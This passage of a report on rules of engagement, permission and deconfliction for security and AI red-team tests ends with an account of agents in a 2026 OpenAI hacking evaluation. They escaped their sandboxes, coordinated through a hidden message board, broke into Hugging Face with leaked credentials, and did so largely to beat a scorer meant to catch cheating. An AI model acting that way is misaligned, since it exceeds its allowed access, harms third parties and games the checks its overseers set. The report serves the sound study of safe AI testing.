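| Tools and memory | Order lookup, email and refunds; no memory between conversations | No other tools connected; a fresh copy each time |
| Credentials | Test-only keys for email and payments | Keys expire at 5 p.m. on March 4 |
| Targets | The agent, in a copy of the shop's system with 200 invented customers | No connection to the real customer database |
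| Exclusions | Real customers, staff mailboxes, suppliers' own systems and anything unlisted | Firewall; testers' signatures |
| Techniques | Lies, false order histories and instructions hidden in emails; no malware or stolen passwords | The attacking model can only send messages to the agent |
| Simulated volume | 40 scenarios × 25 attempts = 1,000 conversations, ten at a time; two emails each, 2,000 in all | Mock mail server; a counter blocks the third email |
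| Live volume | 40 conversations, one at a time; two emails each, 80 in all | Mail goes only to ten test addresses; the same counter |
| Spending | No real money in simulation; one live refund per conversation, up to $5, so $200 in all | The account holds $200 and pays only cards the shop owns |
| Computing | 30 tool calls, ten minutes and $1 per conversation; $1,040 in all | Software ends the conversation at any limit |
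| Duration | Simulation March 1–3, live test March 4, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | Scheduler; a tester watches the live test |
| If the agent is stuck | It may pass the customer to a colleague, which counts as a safe result | Instructions only |
| Contacts and pauses | Phone numbers for the test lead, the duty manager and each supplier; any unlisted recipient or payment pauses the test | Automatic alert; the duty manager can cancel the keys |
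| Data and reports | Four named people may read the transcripts; daily summary, final report by March 12; deletion after 90 days | Access controls; written confirmation of deletion |
| Signatures | Test lead, the shop's chief information officer and the suppliers whose consent the test needs | No keys until everyone has signed |

The numbers have to be consistent with each other. A thousand ten-minute conversations, run ten at a time, take at most 16 hours and 40 minutes, which fits within three eight-hour days with some time to spare. The live test takes at most 6 hours and 40 minutes.

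They also limit what the shop can conclude. If one scenario produces no failures in 25 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. No failures across all 1,000 conversations would put the upper limit on the average failure rate for this mix of scenarios at about 0.3%. If the head of customer service is particularly worried about one kind of fraud, that scenario needs more attempts. About 300 without a failure would lower its upper limit to 1%.

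It helps to ask what would happen if the agent ignored each line. If the agent tried to give away $10,000, the account could pay out only $200. If it never passed a customer to a colleague, the test would lose some information, but nobody outside it would be harmed. However, a line that said only "do not email real customers" would protect them only if the agent obeyed it.

Testers should record what the agent tried to do even when a barrier stops it. If the counter blocks a third email, for example, the attempt should count as a finding, because the agent might have sent that email in normal use. Caldwell and colleagues likewise count a forbidden action as a violation even when the target rejects it.

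People running a model evaluation can use NIST's template almost unchanged if they add the model's configuration, the limits on attempts and computing, and the decision the test will inform. The template alone can't keep the agent within scope, because an agent can understand the scope and still go outside it. Any limit that protects someone outside the test therefore needs a technical barrier to enforce it.

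## Getting permission from every system owner

A signature on the ROE protects a test only if the signer has the power to permit it. Many tests touch systems that belong to several organizations, and each organization can give permission only for the systems it controls.

### How a DoD red team gets permission

Under DoD's 2024 instruction, even an accredited red team needs the authorizing official's approval for each event. A team that finished an exercise in March would presumably need new approval for another in June.

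Suppose an Army red team is testing a supply system that runs on an Army network and exchanges data with a Navy database. The Army's authorizing official can approve the attack on the supply system, but not on the database. To continue into the database, the team needs approval from the Navy's authorizing official and explicit authorization from US Cyber Command. The Army also has to confirm that Cyber Command has given its authorization. If the test is a live assessment or an exercise in the area of a combatant command, such as the one for the Pacific, that command takes part in the board that approves the mission.

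Shared infrastructure could make this chain of permissions very long. An attack that starts outside DoD may have to pass through the gateways between DoD networks and the internet, and whoever runs a gateway could in principle hold up every test. DoD avoids this by directing the commanders and agency heads in charge of those gateways to give red teams access.

The chain works largely because all of these owners belong to one department. If the Navy objects to an Army test, both sides have superiors who can settle the matter. Separate companies usually have only their contracts with each other to settle such a dispute.

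### Testing rights in cloud contracts

When DoD moves a system to a commercial cloud, one of the owners is a company outside the chain of command. DoD gets that company's permission in advance by writing it into the contract.

DoD's cloud memorandum requires accredited testers. In its original 2024 wording, it also requires every contract to include licensing agreements for security work and an "accreditation boundary", which marks the part of the cloud that DoD's approval covers. The boundary matters because other customers share the cloud company's infrastructure and have not agreed to a test. DoD makes the "mission owner", the organization whose system runs in the cloud, responsible for getting these terms and holds the authorizing official accountable for them.

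A private company may do an ordinary penetration test on these systems, but it must first send a detailed description of the test to the mission owner and to the DoD-approved team that defends the system. It also needs the mission owner's written approval, even if the cloud company agrees to the test.

The Department of Defense's *DTM-24-001* (2024) requires the cloud company to check with trusted agents if it suspects that some activity comes from a red team but can't confirm it. Schellman, a firm that audits cloud companies, says DoD's cloud security requirements also add a right for the department to carry out penetration tests on the most sensitive cloud systems. These are the systems at Impact Level 6, the level for classified information up to Secret.

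DoD meant the memorandum to be temporary, and it was originally due to expire in February 2025. DoD has amended it twice but has not replaced it. The Department of War's official list, *Directive-Type Memorandums*, gives May 7, 2026 as the date of the second change and February 27, 2028 as the new expiry date.

### The courthouse arrests in Iowa

In 2019, Iowa's state courts hired the security company Coalfire to test their buildings and computer systems. Two of its testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were jailed, partly because the courts and a county disagreed about who could give them permission to enter a courthouse.

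According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), the contract allowed DeMercurio and Wynn to pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or interfere with alarms. The two men write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the courts authorized physical tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours.

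The arrangement worked at the building that houses the Iowa Supreme Court. By the testers' account, a state trooper came across them, verified their authorization and let them continue. In the morning, their contact at the courts found their business card on his desk and emailed to congratulate them.

Shortly after midnight on September 11, the two men set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse and waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter with the names and phone numbers of state employees who could vouch for them. The deputies reached some of those people and seemed satisfied. DeMercurio and Wynn say the officers told them they were free to go.

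Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. The testers had used a tool to open a door, which Leonard thought broke the rule against forcing doors. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact named in the letter hadn't answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. Leonard had the testers arrested. They spent nearly 24 hours in custody before their release on $100,000 bail, and faced felony charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools.

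The client, the state court administration, said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not "forced entry into a building". But the Associated Press (2019) pointed out that the contract seemed to include plans to try to break into the courthouses. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020.

A clearer contract could have settled whether the client had agreed to a break-in at night, but not whether the client had the authority to agree to one. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the courts to investigate found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision. The firm thought the greatest problem was that the people involved had failed to consider the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses.

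The investigators thought the state courts probably had authority over security in the areas they oversee inside a county courthouse. They could not say whether that authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. Nobody can reach a courtroom without crossing the rest of the building, so even a well-worded letter from the courts might not have covered the route. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such a test.

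A month after the arrests, Iowa's chief justice ordered court administrators to consult local officials before any test and to have a lawyer review every contract. He also banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. The consultation rule addresses the cause of the trouble, but the ban seems broader than necessary. A sheriff who has agreed to a test can act as a trusted agent and keep it from the deputies, which would have preserved most of the secrecy the courts wanted.

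The testers sued the county and the sheriff. The case ended on January 21, 2026, when the defendants agreed to pay $600,000 in return for a release and dismissal. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. He complains that his clients could not hold the courts to account because the courts had legal immunity.

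DeMercurio and Wynn regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorized. It helps clear their names, but because it is not a court ruling, it leaves open whether the state could authorize entry to an entire county building. Testers on similar jobs should ask each signer what gives them the power to sign, and have a contact for every site who will answer the phone in the middle of the night.

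### Who owns what in an AI test

An AI product can have several owners. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which a company builds by combining the model with an interface, data and safety filters. The same model can be part of thousands of systems. Its provider can permit tests of the model but does not control everything a deployer has connected to it.

| Owner | What it can permit | What it can't permit |
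|---|---|---|
| Provider | Attacks on the model and the provider's own safeguards | Access to a deployer's mailboxes, or to data that belongs to the deployer's customers |
| Deployer | Tests of its own agent, accounts and staff | Attacks on the provider or on other companies' services |
| Cloud host | Tests of the machines and services it rents out | Tests that affect other customers' machines |
| Connected services, such as payment and delivery companies | Use of their systems by the agent, within agreed limits | Use of information that they hold for other clients, unless those clients allow it |
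| Users whose data is present | Use of their own information | Use of anyone else's information |

The furniture shop in the earlier example avoided most of these problems by testing its customer-service agent with invented customers. Suppose it instead lets the testers attack the live agent, which can look up parcels in a delivery company's tracking service. The shop's chief information officer signs the ROE. In one scenario, the testers hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to look up 500 parcel numbers in a row.

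The shop sent only 12 of those parcels. If the tracking service doesn't check who sent a parcel, the agent gets all 500 records, and the testers have the names and addresses of 488 people who bought from other companies. The shop agreed to everything the testers did, but the delivery company had given it a key for tracking its own parcels, so it had no right to let anybody use that key to collect other people's records. The delivery company could reasonably treat the lookups as an attack and cancel the key, which would leave the shop unable to answer ordinary customers.

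The provider's monitoring could also detect a stream of hidden instructions and suspend the shop's account, because the shop's signature doesn't change the provider's terms. Telling the model that the shop has approved everything doesn't change them either.

The shop doesn't need a signature from every customer of the delivery company. It is usually easier to remove an owner from a test than to get that owner's permission, and the shop could remove these customers by asking for a test account that contains only invented parcels. If the test has to include real customers' data, European and UK data protection law does not always require each person's consent, but the shop needs a lawful basis for using the data and for letting the testers see it.

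A large deployer could also, like DoD, put testing rights in its supplier contracts. The contracts should name the systems testers may attack and a person to call, and should protect the account from suspension during an agreed test. A small deployer will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, so it has more reason to rely on copies and mock services.

Agents add a difficulty that contracts can't solve, because a test could affect anybody whose systems the agent can reach. With a human team, the scope largely determines which owners will be affected. Hugging Face had no reason to expect to be involved in an OpenAI evaluation, and OpenAI could hardly have asked permission for an attack it did not intend.

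### Testing without a contract

Many evaluators have no agreement with anyone. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave. In the United States, the main law that concerns them is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. A company that suffers a loss can also sue under the act, usually if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year.

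The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his purpose was improper. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

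On that reading, someone who uses a valid account to get a rude or dangerous answer from a chatbot is unlikely to have committed a federal computer crime, even if the provider's terms forbid the attempt. The risk is greater if the prompt gets the evaluator into another customer's files or makes the provider's servers run commands. The Court left open whether a written policy without a technical barrier can put part of a computer off limits.

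Returning to a service after a ban is legally riskier than only breaking its terms. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But it found that Power Ventures did violate the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. An evaluator who opens a second account after a suspension could face a similar argument.

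The Department of Justice gave researchers some further protection in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to improve the security or safety of the kind of product tested or the people who use it.

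The definition fits an attempt to extract private data from a chatbot much better than it fits a study of dialect bias, which most people wouldn't call a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or bind state prosecutors, so it would not have helped DeMercurio and Wynn, who faced state burglary charges.

For most evaluators, though, losing an account is a more likely penalty than prosecution. OpenAI's terms have prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's have prohibited jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) without its authorization. Providers have good reason for such rules, since a criminal and a researcher can send the same prompt. But a researcher who loses an account may lose months of work, and the threat alone can discourage people from testing the most serious risks.

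In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked providers for a legal safe harbor, meaning a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the provider's rules on disclosing flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Because a provider might favor friendly researchers, the paper suggested letting universities or another independent body help decide who qualifies, and giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

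One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The proposal deals with this reasonably well in lawsuits, because the promise would not protect malicious use and a court can look at what somebody did. Account access is harder, because a provider has to decide within hours whether to block a stream of requests for weapons instructions. Independent vetting in advance would help, but like accreditation it would exclude some researchers, so it makes sense to require it only for the most dangerous subjects.

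Providers have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited researchers up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of dangerous requests, and OpenAI ran a similar program for biological risks in 2025. These programs give permission, but mostly to people the provider has selected, for tasks it has chosen. They do little for someone studying a subject the provider would rather avoid.

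In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would restrict it. Like any provider's safe harbor, it can cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher whose test reaches a connected service still needs that service's permission.

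### Official agreements and legal powers

Government testers mostly depend on consent as well. In August 2024, the US body that became CAISI signed its first agreements, which gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models by arrangement with the companies. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum of understanding with the UK government includes sharing technical information with the institute, but it is not legally binding.

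Voluntary agreements have helped these bodies start testing quickly and get information that a reluctant company might hide. But a provider can refuse testing when the results are most likely to embarrass it. The agreements also bind only the provider, so a government tester who wanted to attack the furniture shop's live agent would still need permission from the shop and the delivery company.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission may evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance with the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3% of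 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power fills the largest gap in the voluntary system, although the Commission will need skilled staff to use it. It applies to the provider and its model, and doesn't give the Commission's experts a general right to attack systems that businesses have connected to that model.

Some tests can be illegal even if every system owner permits them. Making or possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images, is a crime in the UK, and the law allows only narrow defenses. A developer that tested whether its model could produce such images might therefore commit a crime. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate authorized testers, including AI developers and child-protection organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation.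 The government also promised to consult experts on keeping the material secure and looking after the testers.

Such an exemption has to be narrow, because a broad one would give offenders an excuse. Naming the permitted testers in advance is a better safeguard than judging good faith afterwards. In this case, AI evaluation needs something close to DoD's system, with an official body deciding who may test.

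Getting permission from every system owner also applies to AI evaluation, with changes. AI evaluators have no equivalent of Cyber Command, which can authorize work across many owners' networks, so they have to rely on contracts, published safe harbors and, in a few areas, legislation. They should list every owner whose systems the test could reach, then get each owner's permission or exclude its systems from the test. This doesn't work for an agent with open internet access, because nobody can list all the owners whose systems it might reach.

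## How defenders tell a test from an attack

Even when every owner has agreed to a test, the analyst who notices a strange login usually doesn't know about the agreement. Staff may shut down a server that people need because they mistake a tester for a criminal, or leave a real intruder in place because they assume the activity is a test. Good deconfliction prevents both mistakes without revealing the test to the people whose reactions it measures.

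### Before the test

DoD requires its red teams to report their activities to the command that defends its networks, so that the command can tell tests from real attacks. That command, named Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN in the 2024 instruction, became the DoD Cyber Defense Command in 2025. US Cyber Command also tracks red team activity across the department. If an Army test set off an alert on a Navy network, the Navy's analysts would have no reason to know about the test, but their superiors could ask a command that knows about it.

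Registration also keeps tests from interfering with other work. An organization has to request a test through Cyber Command if the test might overlap with the tasks of the cyber mission forces, the units that carry out DoD's operations in cyberspace.

The Department of Defense (DoD) relies on trusted agents in each affected part of the network. Supervisors and exercise coordinators have to know whom to contact to tell an exercise from a real event. Under DoD's *Cybersecurity Activities Support Procedures* (2023), penetration testers also work without the organization generally knowing, apart from a network of trusted agents.

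Trusted agents must keep the team's targets, techniques, dates, machines and accounts secret. Analysts who knew the dates would probably watch more closely than usual during the test and relax when it ended. If they knew the team's addresses or usernames, they could find it by searching for those, which would be poor evidence that they could find an attacker they knew nothing about. A leak could also help a real attacker, who might break in during the test hoping to be mistaken for the red team.

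Someone still needs a record of the team's addresses and the traces its tools leave, so that alerts can be checked against it. DoD requires the tested organization and its trusted agents to destroy any such lists after the test and report that they have done so. Defenders could use a leftover list to recognize the next test without getting better at recognizing attackers.

### From an alert to an answer

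Defenders can't always tell a test from an attack by checking a list of the red team's addresses, because an intruder may use the same public tools as the red team, or even a machine that the red team has already broken into. A log of what each tester did, and when, is much better evidence. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing financial firms, testers should log all their actions.

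In a hypothetical example, a trusted agent receives three alerts on the same morning and compares each with the red team's log.

| Alert | Red team's log | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42, repeated failed logins to the payroll server from workstation 118 | 10:41 to 10:43, login attempts on the payroll server from workstation 118 | Ours |
| 11:05, new administrator account on the payroll server | No action on the payroll server after 10:43 | Not ours |
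| 11:20, large file transfer from workstation 118 | Tester using workstation 118 from 10:30 to 11:30, but no transfer | Not ours, unless the tester can account for it |

The file transfer is the easiest to get wrong. The red team was using that workstation at the time, so a hurried trusted agent might well answer "ours". But either a tester forgot to record the transfer or somebody else is using the workstation too. The trusted agent should treat the transfer as an intrusion until a tester confirms making it. The comparison also depends on details such as whether the two sides' clocks agree and whether testers write their entries as they work or at the end of the day.

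The alert has to reach somebody who can make the comparison. In a secret test, as at the invented health agency, the analyst reports it up the normal chain to a trusted agent. Whatever the comparison shows, the analyst doesn't need to hear about the test at that moment.

In the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise, military students defended practice networks. The *CDX 2017 Exercise Directive* required the organizers to place liaisons with the student teams as trusted agents, with authority to make urgent decisions. The attackers had to stop when the organizers told them to, and had to record when and how each access to protected information occurred.

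The *White Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016), from the previous year's exercise, let anyone open a ticket about a question, incident or problem, and made one person responsible for following it to completion. Liaisons could not tell students about the attackers' operations or put such details in any ticket the students could read.

In 2017 the attackers could keep working overnight, although the liaisons were off duty from 10 p.m. to 9 a.m. That gap does little harm on a practice network, but on a live one, someone who can confirm whether activity is part of the test should be on call whenever the testers are working.

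### Control teams in European finance

Under TIBER-EU, a control team inside the firm handles deconfliction. The framework is guidance, and only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding (ECB, 2025). Those standards are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the control team should be as small as possible. It usually includes a senior executive and people who know the firm's systems, and it can include staff from an outside supplier. Everyone else at the firm counts as a defender and should know nothing about the test. A test manager from the supervising authority approves the team's members and works closely with them, but is not a member. During the attacks, the team's leader can expect to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test.

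The control team has to find out what the defenders are doing without taking part in their work, so the ECB wants the team's members to have access to the top of the escalation chain for security incidents. The team lets an escalation continue unless it would harm the business or bring in outsiders who should not be involved. If the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or have called the police, the team's leader pauses the test and resolves the matter while disclosing as little as possible.

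Intervening at that point seems reasonable, since a false report wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part. But the control team must be certain that the activity is part of the test before it tells staff not to call the police. If it is wrong, it stops them from reporting a real crime. The testers' log helps, as do the progress meetings, which must take place at least weekly. The ECB would prefer daily contact as well.

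Firms also have a strong reason to keep the test secret, because the authority may withhold the attestation if a firm improperly tells its defenders. The attestation is the document that lets authorities in other EU countries recognize the result. Secrecy can be awkward for control team members, who must do their normal jobs without arousing suspicion, and the ECB recommends non-disclosure agreements partly to protect them. The defenders learn about the test once the attacks are over. Within ten weeks, they and the testers go through it step by step, comparing what each side did and saw.

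### CISA's no-notice test

US law lets CISA test a federal civilian agency's systems for threats and weaknesses without notifying the agency or getting its consent. CISA can't do this to private companies, and the critical infrastructure organization in its November 2024 report had asked to be assessed.

In 2023, CISA carried out a SILENTSHIELD assessment of a large agency it has not named. The secret first phase took five of the assessment's roughly eight months. Once the red team had achieved its main objectives, it began to imitate a wider and often less skilled range of attackers, hoping to be noticed. It left the system logs intact so investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

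Even this test had trusted agents. The team promptly told them about an unpatched server it had used to get in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw, though CISA's account does not make clear whether this happened at the agency or elsewhere.

After five months, the agency had not once asked whether suspicious activity belonged to the red team, although its security tools had caught several of the team's programs, including the one in the first successful phishing email. Staff did not always review the tools' alerts each day. The tools also did not flag 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic that a bug in one of the team's programs produced in an afternoon.

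Some system administrators noticed odd behavior on the network and investigated it for weeks. The security operations center, which handles intrusions, didn't know about their investigation, and the agency's own incident report left it out. Nobody could have told the administrators whether the activity was a test or an attack, because the question never reached anyone who could pass it on.

The defenders had also grown used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular techniques, and a team with different habits got past nearly all of their detection methods. In any regular testing program, defenders can learn to spot their own testers and still be poor at spotting anyone else.

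In the open phase, which lasted the remaining three months, the red team helped the defenders tell its activity from everything else. An event the team had not caused might be harmless or a sign of a real intruder. The team did not name the affected machines and files, so that the defenders would have to develop their own ways of finding them.

CISA also found that staff had discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the red team controlled. If a trusted agent writes "that one is ours" on a compromised network, a real intruder may read it and learn that defenders will not respond. Defenders and trusted agents should use the phone or another separate channel to discuss whether activity belongs to the red team.

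### Two false alarms

In February 2014, an Army combat commander sent staff a fake email about their retirement savings to see whether they would give away their passwords. According to The Washington Post's *Army pleased its fake phishing got no bites* (2014), the commander acted on his own authority. The email imitated the Thrift Savings Plan, which Nextgov's *It Took Feds 13 Days to Unravel a TSP Cyber Hoax* (2014) describes as serving 4.6 million federal employees and retirees.

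Defense One's *Out-of-control Army phishing test results in new guidelines* (2014) describes a test email meant for fewer than 100 people. It eventually reached thousands at DoD, the FBI, Customs and Border Protection and the Labor Department, mostly because many recipients forwarded it to warn their coworkers.

Nextgov found from internal emails that the Pentagon spent 13 days, from February 11 to 24, trying to confirm that the Army was responsible for the test. The Washington Post says it took nearly three weeks to identify the source, perhaps because it counted from an earlier date. Either is far too long for a question the commander could have answered in one phone call. The investigators apparently had no register of tests to check and no trusted agent to ask.

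During the search, one federal official proposed telling agencies not to use the retirement plan in their exercises. A ban would prevent another scare among savers, but it would also rule out a realistic test, because criminals do imitate retirement plans. Testers could instead ask the plan's managers for permission and give their security staff a contact who can confirm the test immediately. If the managers refuse, the testers can invent a savings plan.

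The Democratic National Committee (DNC) had a similar experience in August 2018. The security company Lookout found a fake login page for VoteBuilder, the party's voter database, and the DNC alerted the FBI. Officials had good reason to fear a real attack, because Russian hackers had stolen the committee's emails two years earlier and the midterm elections were less than three months away.

News of an attempted attack soon became public. Within a day, the DNC's chief security officer, Bob Lord, announced that a third party had built the page for a simulated phishing test. Lord said that the test had not been authorized by the DNC, VoteBuilder or any of the committee's vendors. The Michigan Democratic Party acknowledged that the test was its own.

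The defenders successfully detected the page, and their reaction would have been right for a real attack. But the national committee's staff needed to know that the page was a test, and the people who could have told them worked for a state party. When testers use another organization's name, they should tell that organization's security staff, even if they never touch its systems.

### The cost of guessing

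Checking a log takes longer than deciding that an alert looks like the red team's work, but it can help defenders find a real intrusion. Suppose that an organization gets 500 alerts during a test. The test causes 480 of them, and one of the other 20 comes from a real intrusion.

Responders who go by resemblance wrongly attribute 90% of the non-test alerts to the test, while those who check the action log wrongly attribute 2% of them. For simplicity, we assume both groups correctly identify all 480 test alerts.

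| | Going by resemblance | Checking the log |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dismissing the real intrusion | 90% | 2% |
| Non-test alerts dismissed, on average | 20 × 0.90 = 18 | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 |
| Alerts identified correctly, on average | 482 of 500 (96.4%) | 499.6 of 500 (99.9%) |

Responders who guess are 45 times as likely to dismiss the intrusion, yet their overall accuracy is only 3.5 percentage points lower. When 24 out of 25 alerts come from a test, somebody who attributed every alert to the test would be right 96% of the time and would never catch an intruder. A 90% error rate for real intrusions is plausible because people who see mostly test alerts will naturally expect the next one to be a test too.

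An organization therefore shouldn't judge its deconfliction by the share of correct answers. It could instead generate a few harmless alerts unrelated to the red team and count how many the responders dismiss.

Even if the same intruder set off three alerts, responders who guess and judge each alert independently would still dismiss all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). The figure could be higher in practice, because an intruder who resembles the red team once will probably do so again.

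Gaps in the log cause a less serious error. If testers failed to record the actions behind 5% of their alerts, responders would investigate 24 test alerts as possible attacks, along with nearly all of the 20 that had other causes. They would have about 44 alerts to investigate instead of 20, but there would still be a 98% chance that the real intrusion was among them. When the log is unclear, it is therefore safer to assume that the test did not cause the alert.

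### How much notice to give

Secrecy lets a test measure what defenders do on an ordinary day. If the security staff in the SILENTSHIELD assessment had known an intruder was coming, they would probably have read their alerts every morning, and CISA would not have learned that they normally didn't. But anyone who doesn't know about a test may take drastic action to stop it, or alarm thousands of other people.

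Telling all the defenders about a test can make it less realistic and make a real intrusion easier to miss. An analyst who knows only that a test is under way can attribute any odd event to it, but without a log of the test activity has to guess whether that is correct.

It is better to tell only a few people about a test, chosen so that between them they can stop a server shutdown, a call to the police or a public statement. At least one of them should be reachable at any hour. Some tests need wider notice. In a hospital, where disconnecting the wrong machine could injure a patient, it is worth telling the supervisor on each shift, even though the result will be less realistic.

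Deconfliction also applies to AI evaluation, with some changes. An evaluator can register a test, name contacts and keep a log, and may also need to tell the model's provider, whose monitoring could mistake the test for abuse. Software can record an agent's actions more completely than a human tester would record their own, provided the agent can't alter the record. The log should be searchable within seconds, because an agent can take many steps while two people confirm by phone whether its activity is part of a test.

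Advance registration works less well because evaluators can register only what they expect an agent to do. If an agent strays, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face, the alert may go to a company that has no trusted agent and doesn't know about the evaluation. Evaluators whose agents could reach outside systems should publish a 24-hour contact who can search the logs whenever an outsider asks.

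## The OpenAI evaluation that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on both models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

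The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes mainly from the company's own technical report. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigated the agents' behavior together, but OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their work.

### Warnings from May to July

The trouble started in training, before the ExploitGym runs. On May 12, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the package server, which supplied software to agents in many separate sandboxes. In the note, the agent asked any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and left their own, using the server as a message board.

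Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On the same day, agents in another research project used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced the scanning to the evaluation. They also saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

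The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorized user account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the server. This time OpenAI acted quickly. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, and had a rebuilt server running early on July 6.

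OpenAI had dealt with the flaw but not the behavior that exposed it. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and its significance. On July 7, OpenAI approved a restart, and researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents.

### From the restart to the announcement

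Agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, and later that day they set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. On July 9, they took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Many of the agents stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on July 12. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Neither investigation describes anyone at OpenAI deciding to end the attack.

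Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 in a blog post that described "tens of thousands of automated actions", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

At 12:03 p.m. UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package server. Over the next few hours, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, partly with credentials left over from the earlier activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 p.m., about five and a half hours after the alert.

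OpenAI still saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its own systems, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably connected, and announced the incident on July 21.

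### How many agents took part, and whom they affected

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

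The agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored their tasks. According to Redwood Research's summary of the investigation, they had found a general way to cheat within four hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to get past this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up. The evidence on motives is weaker than the count of agents involved, because METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records and had little time to check their classifications.

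The incident affected Hugging Face the most. The agents obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face as saying that the agents also accessed five customer datasets, but that the intrusion affected no other models, datasets or applications its customers use. OpenAI's statement that the incident had no impact on customer data refers only to OpenAI's own customers.

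The agents used the sandbox rented from Modal as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform remained secure. The agents also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", using a credential that had already leaked. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that company beyond the misuse of the account. The agents also used the accounts of Hugging Face users whose credentials they had found online. None of these people or companies had agreed to take part in a test.

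### The agents' doubts about scope

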